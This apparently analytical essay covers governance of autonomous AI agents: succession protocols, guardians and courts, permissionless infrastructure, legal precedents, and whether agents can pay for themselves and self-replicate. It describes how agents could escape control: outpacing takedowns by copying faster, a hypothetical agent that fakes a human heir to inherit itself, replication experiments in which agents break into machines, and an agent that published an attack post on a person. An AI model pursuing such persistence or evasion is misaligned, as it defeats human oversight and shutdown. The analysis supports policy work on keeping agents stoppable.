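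*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035, requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. After proof of the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.

In the imagined attacks on this rule, criminals fake deaths and also hide real ones, so that whoever has the dead owner's keys can keep collecting the agent's profits. Handing over a valuable agent when a particular person dies also gives somebody a motive for murder. In the last attack, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, invents a human heir and inherits itself with all its paperwork in order. These attacks show that checking documents is not enough if the agent itself can obtain them.

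The similarly speculative *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* has a useful safeguard against thieves who claim that a living owner has died. Anyone who reports a death must put down a deposit, the waiting period is longer when the evidence is weaker, and any authenticated sign of life cancels the claim. For the fund, a stranger's claim that the company had vanished might have to wait 90 days, and one signed message from the company would cancel it. The safeguard doesn't help when a thief has a dead owner's keys, because the thief can fake the sign of life.

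Existing tools mostly pass on assets. Hu and Fangting cite ERC-7878, a proposed Ethereum standard that lets people leave tokens to an heir once their death has been announced and a waiting period has passed. EigenCloud lists an application that keeps a wallet's recovery phrase in an enclave and distributes the money if the owner stops sending selfies and signatures. Neither provides a way to decide who should speak for an agent that has its own followers.

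Silence is also weak evidence that an operator has gone. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking the blog's author after a dispute over a contribution to the charting software matplotlib. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said they had supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. Until then, an outsider could easily have believed the agent had no operator.

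Hu and Fangting reject termination as an answer because their imagined agents run on infrastructure with no off-switch. But a developer can build in a shutdown beforehand, as Spore.fun's did. If the company and all the guardians failed to check in for 90 days, the fund could stop taking deposits, sell its holdings, repay everyone and post a signed farewell, and nobody would inherit its audience. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees warned that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. This matters much less to depositors once they have their money back and can see that the wallet is empty.

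For an agent that manages money or speaks to the public, an orderly shutdown is a better default than letting someone inherit it. If others rely on an agent's work, such as maintaining software, somebody may need to provide a successor. The successor should normally use a new name and explain its connection to the old agent, so people can decide again whether to trust it.

### Who should decide in the last resort

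Guardians can disagree, disappear or turn out to be dishonest, and somebody then has to decide who gets the account.

The operator understands the program best and may be the only party able to repair it, but the seal was meant to exclude the operator. The operator can reasonably hold one guardian's key and have the right to ask for a freeze. If the operator could recover the account alone, the program would no longer be independent of it.

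Users have the most to lose, and they may notice fraud before anyone else. But they are scattered, many won't vote, and an attacker can open many small accounts or buy tokens to outvote them. The right to withdraw protects them better than a vote on the new manager, because each depositor can use it without persuading the others. Followers with no money in the fund have nothing to withdraw, so they depend on a clear public notice.

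The platform can always reassign the account, whatever the program or the guardians decide, so it has to be involved in carrying out any recovery decision. But it is a poor choice to make that decision, because the evidence X has, who opened the account and which devices logged in, favours the operator.

A court can hear the company, the depositors and the guardians, and publish its reasons. It is slow, but the delay is tolerable if the account is frozen in the meantime. Naming guardians also gives the court people it can order to act, which it lacks when an agent has no owner. According to Hu and colleagues, Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered a more formal version of guardianship, in which a charitable trust would hold the agent's assets and its trustees would guide the agent's development. Trustees have legal duties, and a court can replace one who dies or steals.

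A court is therefore the best last resort for recovering the account, and X would carry out its order after public notice. However, a government could use the court to seize an agent it dislikes. Choosing guardians in several countries makes this harder, but also makes a legitimate order harder to enforce.

If three guardians lose their keys, a court can still order X to give the account to somebody, but it can't recreate the keys or make the program transfer the wallet. The fund's withdrawal rule therefore has to work without the guardians, the company or the model, because there may be no other way to recover the money.

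## Whether the powers survive protocols that need no platform

Rules about suspending and recovering accounts matter only while an agent has accounts, and the fund agent could give up most of those accounts. Instead of using X, it could post its trades on a permissionless network, which anyone can use without an account or a company's approval. It could also buy model replies from a service that doesn't check who is paying, and rent computing power from strangers.

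Even when an agent needs nobody's approval, the owner of the machine that runs its model may still be able to refuse it, and so may the company that issues the digital dollars used to pay for the machine. How much of the off-switch remains depends on who these parties are and how quickly the agent can replace them.

### Six things an agent needs

| Need | Platform version | Permissionless version in 2026 | Who can still refuse |
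|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bank account | Wallet holding cryptocurrency or stablecoins | Stablecoin issuers, and sellers who reject the wallet's payments |
| Identity | Verified account with a company | Entry in an ERC-8004 registry | Any service that doesn't accept the entry |
| Public voice | Account on X | Open social protocols such as Nostr | Relay hosts, and the apps people read through |
| Model access | Account with a model provider | Crypto-paid services such as Venice.ai | The service and the companies that host it |
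| Computing power | Account with a cloud company | Networks such as Phala and io.net | Machine owners, data centres and chip makers |
| Ordinary currency | Bank or exchange | Direct trades with other people | Banks, exchanges and trading partners |

Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain itself. But Circle and Tether, the two main issuers of stablecoins, freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar, and agents usually pay their bills in stablecoins because they need a steady currency. Allen and colleagues report that stablecoins make up the overwhelming majority of payments on x402, a system that lets a program pay for web pages or a model's replies as it requests them.

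An issuer can therefore freeze money even in a wallet whose key only the agent has. Suppose the fund keeps $3 million of its $10 million in Circle's token, USDC, and uses USDC to pay its model provider. After a freeze it would still have $7 million in other tokens, but it would have to find another currency that the provider accepts. A freeze only stops the money from moving, but Tether can also cancel frozen tokens and issue replacements to somebody else, which is closer to account recovery.

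Open social networks weaken suspension and account recovery further. On Nostr, an account is a pair of keys. The user signs each post and sends it to relays, servers that store posts and pass them on to readers. A relay's host can delete the agent's posts or refuse new ones, but can't post in the agent's name without the private key. If the fund moved from X to Nostr, the company could no longer talk a support desk into returning the account, and a suspension would remove the agent from only one relay among many. But nobody could recover the account from a thief who had the key, and far fewer depositors would see the posts. Bluesky's protocol is open too, but most people read posts through Bluesky's own app, which can hide an account from them.

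Permissionless access to models still mostly means buying from a company, but one that requires less information from its customers. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells replies from open-weight models for cryptocurrency and requires no account. Venice can still refuse customers, but without accounts it may struggle to single out one agent and have to choose between blocking a whole type of request and blocking nothing. An agent that runs an open-weight model itself has no model provider that could cut it off, but it needs far more computing power.

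Hu and colleagues describe networks such as io.net, which pays people to lend their graphics processors, and Phala, whose machines also offer enclaves. Any owner can withdraw a machine. Chip makers such as Intel can't switch off an enclave, but they can revoke the certificate used to verify its processor, and careful depositors and key services would then reject that machine's attestations. An agent therefore has fewer places to run if it has to prove its independence.

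Ordinary currency is the hardest thing to get without a company. Allen and colleagues explain that US guidance from 2013 puts legal duties on businesses that exchange virtual currency, not on people who use it, so regulation applies mainly where people convert tokens into dollars. An agent that pays other agents in tokens doesn't need to convert them, but its suppliers do, because someone who rents out a graphics processor has to pay an electricity bill. If exchanges refuse tokens from the agent's wallet, its suppliers have a reason to refuse them too.

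### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard that went live on 29 January 2026 and lets agents identify themselves without relying on a company. It defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as an enclave's attestation, but nobody had put it into operation by mid-May.

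No support desk can cancel an agent's ERC-8004 entry, but services can refuse to accept it. Unlike the permanent identifier that Dean Ball proposes, an entry is easy to replace, because anyone who pays the transaction fees can register as many agents as they like. The owner can also transfer an entry, and the new owner takes over its ratings, much as someone who recovers an X account takes over its followers.

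For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They downloaded the files the records link to and looked for groups of reviewers that appeared to be one party posing as many.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Never linked to a file | Valid file that declares a service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated |
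|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% | 73.5% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% | 59.2% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% | 90.6% |

Xiong and colleagues count an agent as functional if it has a valid file and declares at least one service. Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or about 7 percent, meet this test. The true number could be lower, since a declared service may not work, or higher, since the test excludes working agents whose files don't follow the standard exactly. A quarter of the entries on Base have files that don't follow it exactly.

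Mass registration explains part of the gap. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the top 1 percent of wallets own 58.5 percent of the agents. Some of this is innocent. For example, an account linked to a service called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. Many entries also look alike. On BNB Smart Chain, 85 percent of the agents with a usable description use one of two templates, both of which advertise trading.

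Clients can learn even less from the ratings. The standard sets no scale, so the same field may contain a score out of five, a score out of 100, a response time or a sum in dollars. It also allows enormous values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. When they removed the ratings from flagged reviewers, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base had none left. The designers warn against relying on a simple average and expect outside services to do the scoring, but those services would have to start from the same ratings.

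A cloud host that doesn't want to serve a thief therefore learns very little from the registries. It could buy a screening service from a company it trusts, but that company would then become a chokepoint. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that people often make reputation systems practical by setting up trusted authorities, which permissionless networks were supposed to avoid.

### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

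The US government has already tried to cut off software that nobody runs. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which depositor. Its developers had given up the power to change the main contracts. In August 2022, after North Korean hackers used the mixer to launder stolen money, the US Treasury added it to the sanctions list, including the contracts' addresses.

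Within days, Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses, GitHub removed the code and suspended developers' accounts, and firms that connect apps to Ethereum stopped passing on requests to the software's contracts. The contracts kept working for anyone who could still reach them.

A group of users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the department had exceeded its authority. The law lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, and the court held that contracts nobody can own, change or keep others from using are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

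Prosecutors had more success against people. A Dutch court convicted the developer Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Allen and colleagues explain that the legal argument rests on the continuing work of running the service, not on writing contracts that nobody can change.

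The appeals court's ruling would protect the fund less than it protected Tornado Cash, because the fund's program runs on a rented server whose owner can shut it down, and the tokens in its wallet are plainly property. It is harder to say whose property they are. If an agent has no owner and no foreign depositors, the Treasury might not find the foreign interest that the law requires.

The criminal cases also create an incentive to abandon agents, because the law may be harder on people who keep some responsibility for them. A company that keeps paying its agent's server bill is doing the kind of continuing work that prosecutors look for, while a developer who launches an agent and walks away is doing much less of it.

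### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Qu and colleagues divide the path to a fully self-sovereign agent into four levels. Each level takes away one way of stopping the agent.

- At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money. Ending the process or revoking the credentials stops the agent.
- At Level 2, the agent earns at least as much as it spends, but it still depends on one host or on an account that requires proof of identity. Shutting down the host stops the agent.
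- At Level 3, the agent can rent new machines and pass its keys, instructions and memory to copies of itself without human help. Stopping one copy doesn't stop the others.
- At Level 4, the agent can also test and adopt changes to its own strategy and code, so it can adjust when platforms find a way to block it.

TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia blocked, was at Level 1. The fund would be at Level 2 if its fees covered its costs. A single refusal can stop either one. From Level 3 on, Qu and colleagues argue that what matters is speed, and they express this as a condition for persistence:

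λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new copies start running, and the right side is the rate at which others shut copies down. An agent that satisfies the condition survives as a lineage even if individual copies do not last long.

The way the copies share money also affects who can cut off their funds. If each copy had its own wallet, the developer would have neither control nor income. Alternatively, all the copies could use one shared wallet, or each could keep some money and pay part of its surplus into a wallet shared with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay developers to appear first. With a single shared wallet, the developer could cut off every copy's funds by withdrawing the money, and a stablecoin issuer could do the same by freezing it.

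### When copying outpaces removal

Qu and colleagues put no numbers into their condition, but a simple birth–death model shows how it works. Suppose each copy produces b new copies a day on average, and each copy has a daily takedown rate of d. Then

expected copies after t days = starting copies × e^((b − d) × t)

With 0.10 new copies and 0.15 takedowns per copy per day, 100 copies shrink to

100 × e^(−0.05 × 60) ≈ 5

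after 60 days. This is an average. The chance that no copy at all is left by then is about 18 percent, and the lineage is certain to die out eventually.

If copying rises to 0.20 a day while takedowns stay at 0.15, the expected number doubles every 14 days. Luck still matters a great deal at the start, because somebody may shut down the only copy before it has produced another. When b is greater than d, the chance that the whole lineage dies out is

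(d / b)^(starting copies)

A single copy dies out with probability 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, but ten copies all die out with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 percent. The same effort is therefore far more effective early than late.

A single large operation is unlikely to end the growing lineage. If the lineage has reached 100 copies and the authorities remove 90 of them in a day, the ten survivors have a 5.6 percent chance of dying out. At the average rate of growth, they would be back to 100 in about 46 days. To end the lineage, platforms would have to keep the takedown rate above 0.20 per copy per day or slow copying, for example by refusing to rent machines to new copies.

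The model assumes that all copies face the same constant rates, that they succeed or fail independently, and that they never run out of money or machines. Independence is the least realistic assumption. If every copy buys its replies from the same provider, one ban stops them all. Shortages of money and machines would also slow the growth. But if the agent is at Level 4, assuming a constant takedown rate overstates how well the defenders would do, because the agent would learn from each loss.

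### How investigators took down GameOver Zeus

Qu and colleagues mention botnets as software that was rare at first but had lasting effects. A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, is a useful precedent because it had no central server to seize. It infected 500,000 to a million computers, which passed instructions to one another. If that failed, each computer could look for instructions at a changing list of web addresses.

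In June 2014, police forces in several countries acted against both channels at once, with help from security companies and university researchers. They broke the links between the infected computers and redirected the machines to a server the investigators controlled. US court orders let them take over the backup addresses. About a month later, the Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected machines were contacting its server, and that owners and internet providers had reduced infections by 31 percent. Criminals soon released a new version of the software, and the man whom US prosecutors accused of running the botnet remained free.

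So a system with no central switch can sometimes be shut down. The investigators succeeded because they prepared in secret, acted on both channels at once and had court orders. It also helped that every infected computer in the botnet ran essentially the same program, so the same trick worked on all of them. Copies of an agent would share weaknesses too, at least until they began to rewrite their own code.

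The comparison fails in one important respect, which is the owner's incentive to remove the software. Owners of infected computers wanted it gone once they knew about it, but a host who rents a machine to an agent earns money from the arrangement and has a reason not to investigate the agent closely.

### Whether agents can pay their way

Hu and colleagues write that an agent on permissionless infrastructure can keep running forever as long as it can pay for its computing. But hosts can refuse its money, and it is unclear whether agents can earn enough.

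The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 freelance projects that people had paid for, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. AI judges were far too generous and scored one model almost three times too high. Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5 percent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, about twice the score of the next best model.

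A higher success rate doesn't guarantee a profit. The projects were worth $600 on average, so an agent that succeeded at 15.8 percent of them would earn about $95 per attempt if it did equally well on cheap and expensive ones. It would make a profit only if its average cost per attempt, including failures, were less than $95. Clients might also stop hiring a freelancer who fails about five jobs out of six.

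Agents do well in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine for a year. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that each model started with $500 and that Claude Opus 4.6, the leader at the time, finished with just over $8,000 on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since averaged about $15,500. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 ranks sixth.

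Agents have found it harder to sell to real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs let three leading models run five businesses each, with $1,000 of starting capital per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, and it made no sales. Few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, so the test doesn't show that these would have failed in the long run. But the agents started with US bank accounts, debit cards and a card payment service, which a permissionless agent would have to do without.

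Qu and colleagues reply to such doubts that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. At that rate, a week of running the model would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for all other expenses. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and the money came through a platform that could have closed the account.

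### Whether agents can copy themselves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that current systems could not yet combine the abilities needed to escape human control and use them reliably in the real world over long periods. Research since then shows rapid progress, but mostly in easy conditions.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compares two 2025 studies with opposing results. In Pan and colleagues' study, models created running copies of themselves, though Allen and colleagues note that the copies were on the same machine. Black and colleagues tested the separate tasks that copying requires. Models did many of these well but did not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity checks, a platform power that was working in this case. Neither study showed an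 agent continuing to copy itself against realistic obstacles.

Palisade Research, a security lab, then tested whether agents could break into other computers and start working copies there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. In one run, an agent left copies in four countries. The test computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares these environments to "soft jelly" and points out that a large model is easy to notice when it moves across a monitored network.

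In October, Anthropic published self-replication experiments with smaller models and cheap household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication* adds that the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No small model in the tests copied itself across real devices without simplifications like the omitted security steps.

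Estimates of how fast agents could replicate differ enormously. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, but the simulation included an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. According to CoinGape, Anthropic thinks early replicators would take days to double. If they took five days, their net growth would be about 0.14 per copy per day, and defenders could stop it by removing an extra 13 percent or so of the copies each day, which would be hard but imaginable. No procedure that waits for a human reviewer could keep up with doubling every hour.

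An agent that spreads by breaking into devices also doesn't fit the four levels neatly, since it could become persistent without earning money. It wouldn't need a wallet, a registry entry or a host that accepts cryptocurrency, so stablecoin issuers and exchanges would have no service to refuse it. Device makers, internet providers and the owners of the devices would have to stop it. Anthropic therefore recommends better device security and closer network monitoring.

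### Fewer agents or none

Qu and colleagues claim that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. This seems to conflict with what some builders told Hu and colleagues. A developer at a blockchain game studio said that most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or model access. The exception was agents whose entire logic is in smart contracts, because stopping one would mean pausing the whole network. But another interviewee said that blockchains can't run AI agents at all and that enclaves are the only workable option, so the exception may cover very few agents that use a language model.

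The developer was describing ordinary agents in use at the time, while Qu and colleagues ask whether any agent could survive, including one with a substitute for every supplier. None of the experiments has shown an agent that both pays for itself and keeps copying itself in the real world, so the claim that such agents will exist despite central control is still a forecast.

The birth–death model gives some support to the forecast, though not because any one agent is hard to kill. When takedowns outpace copying, every lineage dies out in the end. But people can keep releasing new agents. Suppose they release one a day, and each copy again produces 0.10 new copies and faces 0.15 takedowns a day. The population then settles at an average of

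1 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 20 copies

If platforms doubled the takedown rate to 0.30, the average number of agents would fall to five. The number would not stay at zero for long unless people stopped releasing agents, so keeping it there is a matter for the law as much as for platforms.

Permissionless services also make the remaining powers less precise. X can read the fund's posts and suspend one account for lying. A stablecoin issuer can see payments but not the lies that attracted the deposits. If Intel revokes a processor's certificate, it affects every program that relies on that processor's attestations, whatever the program was doing. Moving away from platforms can therefore make a harmful agent harder to stop and expose honest agents to measures aimed at somebody else.

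Allen and colleagues suggest making up for the missing platforms by building limits into the infrastructure, such as spending caps, limits on how often an agent can transact, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending suddenly jumps. If the fund's program could send no more than $100,000 a day to anyone except depositors, a thief who hijacked the agent would need 100 days to take all $10 million, and depositors could withdraw their money long before that. An honest developer can add such a rule before sealing the program, but someone who releases a harmful agent will leave it out. Stopping that agent would still depend on hosts, token issuers and chip makers.
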